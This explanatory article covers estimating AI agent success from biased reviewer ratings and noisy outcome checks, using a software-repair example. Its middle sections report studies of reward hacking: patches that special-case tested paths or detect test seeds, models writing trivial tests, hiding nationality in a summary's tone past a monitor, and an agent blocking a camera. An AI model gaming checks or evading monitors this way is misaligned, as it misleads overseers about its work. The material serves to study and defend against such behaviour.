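# Combining Cheap, Biased Human Ratings with Scarce Ground-Truth Outcomes When Training AI Agents

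## Two kinds of feedback and how they err

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in some setting and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did. Training then makes the actions that led to high reward more likely.

Two common sources of reward are human ratings and outcomes. A human rating is a quick judgment, such as approve or reject, that a person makes after watching the agent but before anyone knows the result. An outcome is the measured result of the task, such as a win in a game or a program that no longer crashes. Ratings are cheap, so there are usually a lot of them, but they tend to be off in a consistent direction. Outcomes are rare and noisy but right on average. An engineer who has some of each must decide how much to trust them.

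### How an agent learns from reward

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. For every situation it gives the probability of each action open to the agent. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, a survey of ways in which people can guide learning agents, set out the standard form of the problem. At each step t the agent observes a state, picks an action and receives a reward r_t. Learning is a search for the policy π with the highest expected total reward:

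$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over many episodes under that policy, where an episode is one run of the task from start to finish. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The reward is the only part of the formula that describes what a good chess move or a good software repair looks like, so an error in the reward becomes an error in what the agent learns to do.

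For many tasks, the only reward that people can define without much argument comes at the end. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) gives the example of chess, where a winning move earns +1, a losing one −1, and every other move 0. This reward is sparse because almost every move earns zero. It is also delayed, since a blunder on move ten isn't penalized until the game is over. The survey's example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where points are so rare that an agent has to explore for a long time before it has anything to learn from.

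Agents that repair software have the same problem. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes episodes of tens or hundreds of actions, in which the agent searches the code, reads and edits files, and runs tests. At the end, a test suite returns a single pass or fail. An episode that passes may include pointless detours or edits that temporarily broke something, while one that fails may include finding the right file and fixing half the bug. If training gives every action in an episode the same credit, it rewards the detours in passing episodes and penalizes the useful steps in failing ones. These errors tend to average out over enough episodes, but each episode takes time and computation, and many outcomes that people care about take far longer to arrive than a test result.

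### Rich yet flawed, poor yet flawless

Knox and Stone had already built TAMER, a system in which a person trains an agent by sending it positive and negative signals as it works. They describe human reinforcement as "informationally rich yet flawed" and the task's reward as "poor yet flawless".

They call a trainer's feedback "rich" because a trainer who watches an agent has some idea of where its behavior will lead. A chess coach can object to a hanging queen before the game is lost, and the only delay is the time it takes to form the judgment and send it. Each signal therefore helps separate good behavior from bad, which a string of zero rewards cannot do, although a trainer may choose to send few signals. Ratings are also easy to give. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a sports coach can give an athlete useful feedback without being able to perform at the athlete's level.

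Human trainers make mistakes, often have low standards, and get bored. The survey adds that some trainers reward good actions and ignore bad ones, while others mostly punish. The same trainer can also change over time, warmly praising a small improvement at first and then giving no feedback once the agent makes it a habit.

The task reward is "flawless by definition" because, together with the rules of the environment, it determines which policies count as optimal. This applies only to the task as somebody coded it, so even a test suite that passes broken repairs is flawless in this sense. Still, the contrast with human feedback fits Knox and Stone's earlier experiments, where agents that learned from people improved quickly but many agents that learned from the task reward alone later overtook them.

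"Flawed" covers two different problems, though, and they need different remedies. Slips of attention can push a rating either way, so they largely cancel over thousands of ratings. Errors from low standards don't cancel, because they push every rating in the same direction. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, list two separate qualities that feedback should have: precision, which means that ratings of the same thing stay consistent, and unbiasedness, which means that ratings have little systematic error. As an example of systematic error, they cite earlier research showing that people who rate agents tend to give more positive ratings than negative ones.

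### A software-repair agent in numbers

Suppose a company runs an agent that repairs bugs, and a repair succeeds if the bug stays fixed for a month. The company wants to know the agent's success rate, which is actually 0.60. Reviewers approve or reject each repair when the agent submits it. They approve 89% of the repairs that will succeed and 42% of those that will fail. The company has 2,000 of these ratings. It has also picked 50 repairs at random and waited the month to learn whether each one succeeded. A ground-truth check is paying or waiting to learn the outcome of one episode, in this case one repair.

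Out of every 1,000 repairs, 600 succeed and 400 fail. Reviewers approve 534 of the successes and 168 of the failures, a total of 702, or about 70%. The approval rate is higher than the 60% success rate because reviewers wrongly approve more repairs (168) than they wrongly reject (66).

Both averages estimate the success rate, which the company cannot observe directly. The bias of an estimate is the average difference between it and the true value. The approval rate has a bias of +0.10. The average of the 50 outcomes has a bias of zero, because the company chose the repairs at random and recorded their actual outcomes.

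Variance measures how much an estimate would scatter if the company collected the data all over again. Its square root, the standard error, is easier to read because it is in the same units as the estimate. For a yes-or-no quantity with rate p and n independent observations, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is √(0.60 × 0.40 / 50) = 0.069 for the outcomes and √(0.70 × 0.30 / 2,000) = 0.010 for the ratings. In roughly 95 out of 100 repetitions, the outcome average would fall between 0.46 and 0.74, a wide range centered on the true value of 0.60. The rating average would fall between 0.68 and 0.72, well above the true value. Collecting 20,000 ratings would shrink their standard error to 0.003 but the average would still be about 0.10 too high, so the company would be even more certain of a wrong number.

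To compare the two estimates on one scale, statisticians usually use the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared distance between estimate and truth. It splits neatly:

$$\text{MSE} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Mean squared error equals variance plus squared bias. The error in any single estimate is the difference between the estimate and its long-run average, plus the difference between that average and the truth. When we square this sum and average it over repetitions, the first difference gives the variance and the second gives the squared bias. The cross term vanishes because an estimate's deviations from its own average are zero on average.

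| Source | Observations | Long-run average | Bias | Standard error | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 50 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.069 | 0.0048 |
| Ratings | 2,000 | 0.70 | +0.10 | 0.010 | 0.0101 |

In this example, the MSE from 50 outcomes is about half the MSE from 2,000 ratings. With only 20 outcomes, the variance would be 0.0120, and the ratings would be the better single source despite their bias. The two sources have equal MSE at about 24 outcomes. Beyond that point, no number of extra ratings would close the gap, because almost all of the ratings' MSE is squared bias.

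The ratings are still worth keeping once the company has 50 outcomes, because they help predict which repairs hold up. Approved repairs succeed 76% of the time, compared with 22% for rejected ones. The correlation between a repair's rating and its outcome is about 0.50, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means the two have no linear relationship and 1 means they increase together along an exact straight line.

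Correlation and bias are separate. Reviewers who approved 60% of repairs at random would have no bias and a correlation of zero. A reviewer who scored every repair on a numerical scale, always exactly 0.1 too high, would have a correlation of 1 and a bias of +0.1. The second reviewer is far more useful, provided the company learns of the 0.1 error. To do that, it needs a paired sample, a set of episodes for which it knows both the rating and the outcome. The 50 checked repairs are a paired sample because reviewers rated them too.

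The numbers in the example are invented, and real ones look different. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 pull requests (proposed code changes) that AI coding agents had written and popular open-source projects had merged. Of the 4,505 that they could observe for a full 30 days, 22.9% drew a later change that looked like a fix to the same code, and 4.5% drew one that closer checking confirmed as a fix. These rates are best compared with the 24% of approved repairs that fail in the example, which is close to the first rate and about five times the second. Even this comparison is rough, because code can be merged without human review. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites earlier research in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review.

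Reviewers are fallible in practice. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an experiment in which Le and colleagues had 35 professional developers judge 189 patches, with five independent verdicts on each. All five agreed on 118 patches, or 62.4%. Disagreement on the rest is evidence of noise but reveals little about bias, since five developers with the same weakness for tidy-looking code could agree on a wrong verdict.

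### The same label can be cheap or trusted

So far the human rating has been the cheap, biased signal and the outcome the expensive, trusted one. *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward* (Lee and Kosorok, 2026) studies this arrangement in general form. After each action, the learner sees a free early signal, the surrogate, and then decides whether to pay for the primary outcome, which alone defines how good the action was. The paper mentions health apps, where a phone can record a user's activity right after a prompt but broader effects on health are harder to measure. A reviewer's approval of a software repair fits the role of surrogate equally well.

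In much recent work, human labels serve as the scarce ground truth rather than the cheap, biased signal. Companies now use language models to judge other models' answers, and human labels are slow and expensive by comparison. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, treat the human label as the truth and the AI's verdict as a noisy stand-in for it. They have a large set of answers with only AI verdicts and a small set with both kinds of label. Estimates from the small set alone have high variance, while estimates from the AI verdicts alone are biased. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, face the same trade-off when they train language models on a few human labels and many AI labels, and note that AI judges tend to favor long or flattering answers.

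The mathematics does not change when the roles do. In Chen and colleagues' yes-or-no case, the share of items that the cheap rater approves is

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

where θ is the true rate, q₁ is the chance that the rater approves a good item, and q₀ is the chance that it rejects a bad one. Put in the repair reviewers' figures and the result is 0.89 × 0.60 + 0.42 × 0.40, the same 70% as before. The formula also shows that a bias of +0.10 is no fixed trait of these reviewers. If the agent improved until 80% of its repairs succeeded, the same reviewers with the same habits would approve 79.6%, and their bias would almost disappear.

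The meaning of a "corrected" estimate does change with the roles. Suppose the company replaces its reviewers with an AI judge that approves 80% of repairs, then corrects the judge against a sample of human approvals. A perfect correction would bring the estimate down to 0.70. This would remove the gap between the judge and the reviewers, but not the gap between the reviewers and what happens to the software a month later. Frankel and colleagues' methods can carry over to human ratings and real outcomes, but in their setting an unbiased result is unbiased relative to human judgments.

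This leaves the company with two questions. The first is how to estimate the success rate from 2,000 ratings that are too high on average and 50 noisy outcomes, and how much weight to give the ratings. The second is what the agent will learn to pursue once the ratings become part of its reward. Training on approvals makes an agent better at earning approvals, and reviewers approve 42% of failed repairs. Training would therefore reward many repairs that look finished but aren't, and collecting more ratings of the same kind wouldn't change that.

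## Checking that the outcome signal is correct

The comparison of 2,000 ratings with 50 outcomes relied on the outcomes being right on average. If they aren't, correcting the ratings against them copies the outcomes' bias into the result. The company should therefore check its outcomes for bias before combining them with the ratings.

Knox and Stone called task reward flawless because the coded reward defines the task. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from what the designer wanted. It defines reward hacking as earning high reward in a way the designer would reject, and attributes it to a mismatch between the designer's intentions and the reward function. Such a mismatch is unlikely in chess, because everyone agrees on what winning means. In StarCraft, people tacitly assume extra rules, such as a limit on actions per minute. In open-ended work such as conversation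 or using a computer, hardly anyone can write down a reward that matches the intention.

The coded reward determines which policy is optimal, but not whether anybody wants that policy. The company wants the bug gone, and a month without a recurrence is evidence that it is gone, but not proof.

### When the check makes mistakes

Suppose an automated monitor decides whether each bug stayed fixed. It passes 10% of the broken repairs, because nobody happened to trigger the bug that month, and fails 20% of the sound ones, because unrelated crashes set it off. If 600 of 1,000 repairs are sound, the monitor passes 480 of those and 40 of the 400 broken ones. The measured success rate is therefore 0.52, while the true rate is 0.60.

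The monitor's pass rate, p, follows the same formula as a cheap rater's approval rate. With a for the false-pass rate, b for the false-failure rate and θ again for the true rate, it is

$$p = (1-b)\theta + a(1-\theta) = a + (1-a-b)\theta$$

and solving for θ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p-a}{1-a-b} = \frac{0.52-0.10}{1-0.10-0.20} = 0.60$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, to AI judges. They also show that the observed rate is too high when θ is below a/(a + b) and too low when θ is above it. For this monitor the crossover is at one third, so an agent with a true rate of 0.20 has an observed rate of 0.24, and one with a true rate of 0.80 has an observed rate of 0.66. A true improvement from 0.60 to 0.80 would appear as a gain of 14 percentage points instead of 20.

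The correction also magnifies the noise, because it divides by 0.70. With 50 outcomes, the standard error rises from 0.071 to 0.101 and the MSE barely improves, from 0.0114 to 0.0102, which is no better than the MSE from the 2,000 biased ratings. With 500 outcomes, the correction is well worth making because it cuts the MSE from 0.0069 to 0.0010.

Those figures assume that the company knows a and b. In practice, it has to estimate them from repairs whose true state it has established another way, such as by having engineers investigate 100 chosen at random. With that sample, the corrected rate has a standard error of about 0.052 under Lee and colleagues' variance formula, even with unlimited monitor readings. Averaging the results of the 100 investigations would give a standard error of 0.049. The correction helps later, when the company reuses the same error rates on new batches of repairs,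 but it stays valid only while those rates hold.

The denominator, 1 − a − b, which statisticians call Youden's index, also matters for training. For this monitor it is 0.70, the difference between the average reward for a sound repair (0.80) and for a broken one (0.10). *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the index's role in GRPO, a common training algorithm that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task. In that analysis, if the index is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear and errors in the reward only slow learning. If it is zero, the model drifts, and if it is negative, training makes the model worse. Experiments in which a small model wrote Python under randomly injected errors showed the same boundary. The analysis assumes, however, that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right.

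### When outcomes come back selectively

Even with a perfect monitor, the company would misjudge the success rate if the results it saw weren't representative. Suppose it skips the random sample and waits for customers to write in, and they report 5% of successes but 10% of failures. If 600 of 1,000 repairs succeed, the company hears about 30 successes and 40 failures. It would then calculate a success rate of 30/70, or 0.43, when the true rate is 0.60.

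Inverse-probability weighting corrects for the difference in reporting rates. It weights each report by one divided by the probability that such a case is reported. A success had a 1-in-20 chance of being reported, so each reported success counts as 20 successes. Each reported failure counts as 10 failures because a failure had a 1-in-10 chance.

$$\frac{30 \times 20}{30 \times 20 + 40 \times 10} = \frac{600}{1{,}000} = 0.60$$

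Weighting the reports works only if every kind of outcome has some chance of being reported. If customers never mentioned successes, no weight could correct for the missing ones. The company also needs to know the reporting probabilities, and it can't learn them from the reports, because 30 successes and 40 failures are consistent with many different true rates. If it believed that customers report 8% of failures, its estimate would be 0.55. To learn the probabilities, it has to follow up on a random sample of the repairs that nobody wrote in about. It can avoid the problem by choosing the 50 repairs at random in the first place and waiting for all 50 results.

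### When the agent games the check

Both corrections treat the error rates as fixed, but training can change them. An agent rewarded for passing a check can learn to pass it without doing the work.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often AI models succeeded when they tried to write patches that passed a task's tests but behaved differently from the reference fix. Rajan ran the code to confirm each case. On 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4%, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8%. So a false-pass rate measured with today's agent may be far too low for a stronger one.

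Rajan also examined 873 patches from the data behind an open coding agent, all of which had passed their tests. Of these, 19.4% gave a different answer from the reference fix on a case the bug report described. Many of the differences were harmless, and an AI reviewer judged 6.9% of the patches wrong. No person labeled the patches, but some are hard to defend. One contained a special case that skipped the exact path the test checked. Another detected the test's random seeds and returned answers from a table.

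Suppose the repair agent learns tricks like these, so that the monitor passes 50% of broken repairs instead of 10%, while the true success rate falls from 0.60 to 0.50. Although the agent has become worse, the monitor's reading rises from 0.52 to 0.65, and the company's estimate rises from 0.60 to 0.79 if it applies its old correction.

A model can't trick a compiler, but a program can compile and still be wrong. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of checker error, Gupta and Joshi (2026) make the same point about Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody still has to make sure that the statement captures the intended problem. Some researchers think that automatic checks mostly rule out errors in the outcome signal. The review cites a survey in which Srivastava and Aggarwal argue that a model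 can't trick a compiler or a proof checker.

### How often real checks err, and what training does with the errors

Checks that compare an answer with a key tend to be too strict. In Gupta and Joshi's review, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based mathematics checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers on average. Such checkers do much worse on answers in unusual formats. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested one that recognized only 10.1% of correct answers on hard-to-verify problems, which would make a success rate of 0.60 appear to be 0.06. The paper's method, HERO, is a response to this strictness. AI judges are more often too lenient. One that Gupta and Joshi cite accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones.

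For software repair, the most direct evidence comes from *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks whose hidden tests decide the reward. Two AI models looked for test conditions that a correct fix might fail, then wrote such a fix and ran the tests on it. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had a test that rejected a reasonable fix. For example, one task asked for a warning message without giving its wording, but the test accepted only the original developers' exact sentence. Of the distinct patches that passed, 26.1% were wrong because they broke something that had worked before. In the monitor example, only 40 of 520 passes, or 7.7%, are wrong.

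These errors affected what the model learned. The team trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 512 original tasks and, separately, on 512 audited tasks of matched difficulty. The model trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher on two held-out benchmarks. Dropping every task that the model never solves takes less work than auditing, but it brought no such gain. GRPO learns only from tasks where some attempts pass and others fail, so tasks whose tests reject everything have almost no effect on training. The filter kept the flawed tests that the model sometimes passed, and those did affect training. The audited set also had hard tasks whose tests a correct fix could pass, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from these tasks and how much came from avoiding flawed tests.

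Researchers disagree about how much errors in the outcome signal harm training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reversed all the test results for a randomly chosen share of tasks, drawing new ones each time. With 20% reversed, an 8-billion-parameter model finished within one point of a model trained on clean results, although the confidence interval allows a loss of 2.9 points. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model on wrong answer keys built from a model's own mistakes, and it scored 8–10% lower than one trained on correct keys. They also showed that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong keys used in earlier evidence of robustness were correct.

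These results are consistent once random errors are separated from persistent ones. Random errors largely average out, because a good answer marked wrong once is marked right at other times, but a wrong answer key rewards the same mistake every time. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested the difference directly by planting errors in an arithmetic checker. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved as usual, but with a delay. When the checker accepted anything that contained the word "python", a model learned to write code-like text with made-up results, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero. Accepting anything that contained "Certainly" did less harm, because a model can open with that word and still do the sum, but accuracy levelled off below what was reached with a correct checker.

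A persistent false pass doesn't always do visible harm, though. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models on short programming problems, using either the original tests, about three per problem, or roughly a hundred extra tests per problem. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, yet held-out performance differed by only 0.20 points. The models seem to have kept making their existing mistakes rather than learning to exploit the gaps in the tests. They had at most about 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, so a stronger agent or a longer run could behave differently. Zhang's most useful result for the company may be that running the extra tests on solutions sampled before training predicted well which problems would reward wrong code.

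An overall error rate is therefore not enough. The company should look at which broken repairs pass and ask whether the agent could learn to produce more of them. It can also measure false passes as a share of all wrong answers and false failures as a share of all correct ones, as *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) does. The paper cautions that a false-pass rate of zero applies only to the cases tried.

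### When human foresight is the safer signal

A person's forecast is sometimes a safer guide than the outcome. This can happen when an agent's early actions influence how its later ones are scored. Ordinary reinforcement learning sums rewards to the end of the episode, so it reinforces any early action that leads to a high score, even if nobody understands why the score was high.

MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, removes the incentive to set up later rewards. Training scores an action a in state s only by

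$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a) = r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action led to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only from steps that look useful to the overseer in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings built to make cheating possible:

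- **Writing tests and code.** A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a solution, which earned reward for passing those same tests. An AI grader checked that the tests were correct but ignored how much they covered. Under ordinary training the model wrote correct but trivial tests, followed by code that passed them and didn't solve the problem. With MONA it earned less reward and did better on held-out tests.
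- **Loan decisions.** A model summarized a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided from the summary alone. The researchers had made nationality a perfect predictor of the rewarded decision. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, where the monitor missed it. The MONA model scored about as well as anyone could without using nationality.
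- **Blocks and a camera.** In a simple grid world, a camera was supposed to end the episode once the agent had pushed one block into a hole. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera and collected the reward for two blocks. The MONA agent pushed in one.

In the two language-model settings, both methods received the same feedback at every step, so the difference came from how far ahead each method optimized. The source of the approval also mattered. When the team replaced the overseer's forecast in the loan task with the result of letting a frozen model finish the job, the cheating came back because the summary's tone could steer the frozen model too. Correcting human ratings with outcomes may therefore carry a loophole into the ratings if the agent can game the outcome.

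MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. Reviewers approve 42% of the failed repairs, and an agent trained on their approval would still learn to produce repairs that merely look finished. MONA also gives up good strategies that no overseer would foresee, such as move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of that time and recommended better monitoring first. MONA makes sense for the company only where reviewers can judge each step well and the agent can influence the final check.

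### When neither signal is unbiased

If both the outcomes and the ratings are biased, the company can still put limits on the bias. For example, if it knows only that the monitor's false-pass rate is between 5% and 15% and its false-failure rate is between 15% and 25%, an observed pass rate of 0.52 implies a true rate between (0.52 − 0.15)/0.70 = 0.53 and (0.52 − 0.05)/0.70 = 0.67.

The company should carry this range through everything it calculates from the outcomes. The reviewers' approval rate of 0.70 is too high by somewhere between 0.03 and 0.17, so the company knows the direction of their bias but not much about its size. If it reports the midpoint, 0.60, it could be wrong by 0.07, which can add as much as 0.005 to the MSE however many outcomes it collects. Sampling noise is the larger problem with 50 outcomes, but with 5,000, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the monitor.

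A small inspection can supply such limits. Zhu and Kang checked 100 of their AI judge's decisions by hand and found no errors, which puts the true error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. At a higher rate, 100 decisions would all be correct less than one time in twenty. The range should also account for cases that an inspection can't settle. In the SWE-Gym audit, the AI models couldn't agree that another 37.3% of passing patches were correct. Even if the models were right about all the rest, the share of wrong patches could be anywhere from 26% to 63%.

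To narrow the range, the company can pay for a third measurement that is too expensive to use everywhere, such as having engineers reproduce the original bug and test the repair by hand. It should choose the repairs at random and include some that the monitor failed, or it will learn nothing about false failures. The expensive measurement needs checking too. When Rajan asked an AI model to write better tests, the reference fix failed 61.9% of them. Two of the SWE-Gym auditors, who reviewed 45 flagged test conditions without seeing the AI verdicts, both agreed with the flag on 33 of them.

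Training can also use a trusted checker. Egashira and colleagues switched between their faulty checker and a perfect one. Using the perfect checker on every tenth step was mostly enough where accuracy had only stalled, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the behavior that exploited the faulty checker while also learning to do the arithmetic.

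## Measuring the bias and noise of human ratings

Once the company trusts its outcomes, it can use them to measure the bias and noise of its reviewers' ratings. The arithmetic is simple, but 50 paired repairs are too few for precise estimates.

### The paired-sample procedure

1. Draw repairs at random from everything the reviewers rated, including the repairs they rejected. The company has to install some rejected repairs, perhaps on a test system, or it will never learn how many of them would have worked.
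2. Record each rating before anyone knows the outcome. Don't tell reviewers which repairs are in the sample, because they may take more care over those.
3. Count an approval or a success as 1 and a rejection or a failure as 0, then subtract the outcome from the rating. The difference is +1 for a wrong approval, −1 for a wrong rejection, and 0 when the two match.
4. Average the differences to estimate the bias. Divide their standard deviation by the square root of the number of pairs to get the standard error.
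5. Compute the correlation between ratings and outcomes, then repeat all these figures for each type of repair.

In a typical sample of 50 repairs, the reviewers wrongly approve 8 and wrongly reject 3, so the estimated bias is (8 − 3)/50 = +0.10. Its precision depends on the variance of the difference between the rating R and the outcome Y. With a correlation ρ of 0.5, this is

$$\text{Var}(R-Y) = \sigma_R^2 + \sigma_Y^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_R\sigma_Y = 0.21 + 0.24 - 2(0.5)(0.458)(0.490) = 0.226$$

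where σ is a standard deviation. The standard error is √(0.226/50) = 0.067, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to +0.23. The reviewers could be unbiased, or they could be twice as generous as they look. Only the 11 mismatches give any hint of the direction. If wrong approvals and wrong rejections were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 would still occur about 23% of the time.

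To estimate the bias within a margin m at 95% confidence, the company needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.226}{m^2}$$

pairs. A margin of 0.05 takes about 350 pairs, and half that margin takes about 1,400. If the company only wants to know whether its reviewers are biased at all, about 180 pairs give it an 80% chance of detecting a true bias of 0.10.

### Why bias is as hard to measure as success

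The company already has 2,000 ratings, so it may hope to get the bias cheaply by comparing their average with the outcomes of a few other repairs. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, explain why this doesn't work. When the two estimates come from independent samples, their variances add:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta_b - \hat\theta_u) = \text{Var}(\hat\theta_b) + \text{Var}(\hat\theta_u) \geq \text{Var}(\hat\theta_u)$$

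Here θ̂_b is the possibly biased estimate from the ratings, and θ̂_u is the unbiased estimate from the outcomes. The estimated bias is therefore at least as noisy as the outcome average. In the example, its standard error is 0.070, compared with 0.069 for the success rate. With 2,000 ratings, the company knows the approval rate almost exactly. If it also knew the bias, it could subtract that from the approval rate to get the success rate, so the bias can't be much easier to estimate than the success rate.

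Pairing can help because the approval rate and the success rate both depend partly on which repairs are sampled. If a sample happens to contain many easy bugs, both rates go up, and subtracting one from the other cancels much of the increase. With 50 ratings and 50 outcomes, the standard error of the bias estimate would be 0.095 if they came from different repairs and 0.067 if they came from the same ones.

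That is still only slightly better than the 0.070 from comparing 50 outcomes with the large pool of ratings. If the correlation were below about 0.46, the paired difference would be noisier than that comparison. Pairing helps more when ratings correlate more strongly with outcomes. When 70% of repairs get approval and 60% succeed, the highest possible correlation is 0.80, which requires reviewers to approve every repair that works. The standard error from 50 pairs would then be 0.042, and about 140 pairs would be enough for a margin of 0.05. If a reviewer's numerical scores were always exactly 0.1 too high, and the company knew that the error never varied, one pair would be enough to measure the bias.

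Even at a correlation of 0.5, the company should collect pairs, because separate samples can't show how often reviewers approve failures or reject successes.

### Random error, constant offset and bias gap

An average bias of +0.10 may be harmless or serious, depending on where it comes from. Suppose half the agent's repairs come with a one-line description ("plain") and half with a long, confident explanation ("polished"). Plain repairs succeed 65% of the time and polished ones 55%. The table compares two groups of reviewers that could produce the same overall approval rate.

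| Type of repair | Success rate | Approval rate, equally generous to both | Approval rate, generous only to polished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Polished | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Reviewers who overrate both types by 0.10 still rank plain repairs higher. Other reviewers have a bias of 0 on plain repairs and +0.20 on polished ones. This difference of 0.20 is the bias gap, and here it is large enough to reverse the ranking.

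Random error, such as a slip of attention, does not consistently push ratings in one direction. Metz and colleagues suggest estimating it by asking for feedback on the same item several times. Measuring bias requires a reference set with known answers.

Estimating the gap in bias between two types to within 0.05 would take about 1,400 pairs in total, four times as many as estimating the average bias. With 25 pairs of each type, the standard error of the gap is about 0.13. The company should therefore choose a few types to test in advance. If it tested 20 types that had no real gap, at 95% confidence, it should expect about one to show a gap by chance.

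It should also define types of repair by what reviewers could see when they rated them. Sorting repairs by outcome would be misleading, because reviewers can only be too harsh on successes (a bias of −0.11 in the example) and too generous on failures (+0.42).

Bias can differ between bug types even when reviewers treat every type the same way. Reviewers who approve 89% of successes and 42% of failures on every type have almost no bias on a type that the agent fixes 80% of the time. On a type that it fixes only 30% of the time, the same reviewers approve 56% of fixes, a bias of +0.26. If the company reports both error rates for each type, it can see whether reviewers are treating the types differently or the agent is worse at one of them.

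Asking reviewers to choose the better of two repairs removes a constant offset, because the offset applies to both. It may also reduce noise. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practicing attorneys evaluate AI-written legal work that the team had produced at three intended levels of quality. The attorneys' direct comparisons matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for their scores on a detailed checklist, which took more than twice as long. But comparisons don't remove a bias gap. Reviewers who favor polished explanations would still choose too many repairs that come with them.

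### What studies of human raters have found

People who train agents tend to give more positive feedback than negative. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, had 18 people teach a virtual robot to bake a cake by sending it positive and negative signals. On average, 69.8% of a person's signals were positive, and most people already favored positive signals in the first quarter of training, well before the robot behaved correctly. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, reexamined two earlier experiments and found that 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive reward than negative, while the other gave equal amounts. Eight of these trainers had agents that couldn't clear even ten lines in a game of Tetris.

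The direction of the bias is clear from these figures, but its size is not, because nobody compared individual signals with a correct answer. Some of the surplus may not be misjudgment, since several of the cake trainers believed the robot would learn better from encouragement. Fifteen of the 18 also rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf, apparently to steer the robot toward it. An algorithm that treats such a signal as a rating of the robot's last action uses it in a way the trainer did not intend.

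Ratings also depend on what the rater has come to expect. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal by giving feedback on a slider from −50 to 50. The dog followed a script. In the first two episodes it behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group, and in the third it took the same acceptable route for every group. On average, people rated the first step of that route +9.8 if the dog had behaved badly before, −18.3 if it had behaved acceptably, and −10.8 if it had behaved well.

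MacGlashan and colleagues argue that people rate how much better or worse an action is than the agent's usual behavior. On this view, the trainers were rating improvement rather than predicting success, so they weren't mistaken. A reviewer who has spent a month rejecting broken repairs might likewise approve a mediocre one because it is an improvement. The bias the company measures therefore depends on both its reviewers and its current agent, so the company needs to measure it again as the agent changes.

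The bias of human ratings can depend on how confident a text sounds. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had AI models write some texts in an authoritative style and others in a cautious one. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the text was assertive. They also reported more factual errors in cautious text than in ordinary text, while the researchers found fewer. The crowdworkers therefore judged the assertive text to be more factually accurate than the cautious text, when it was less accurate.

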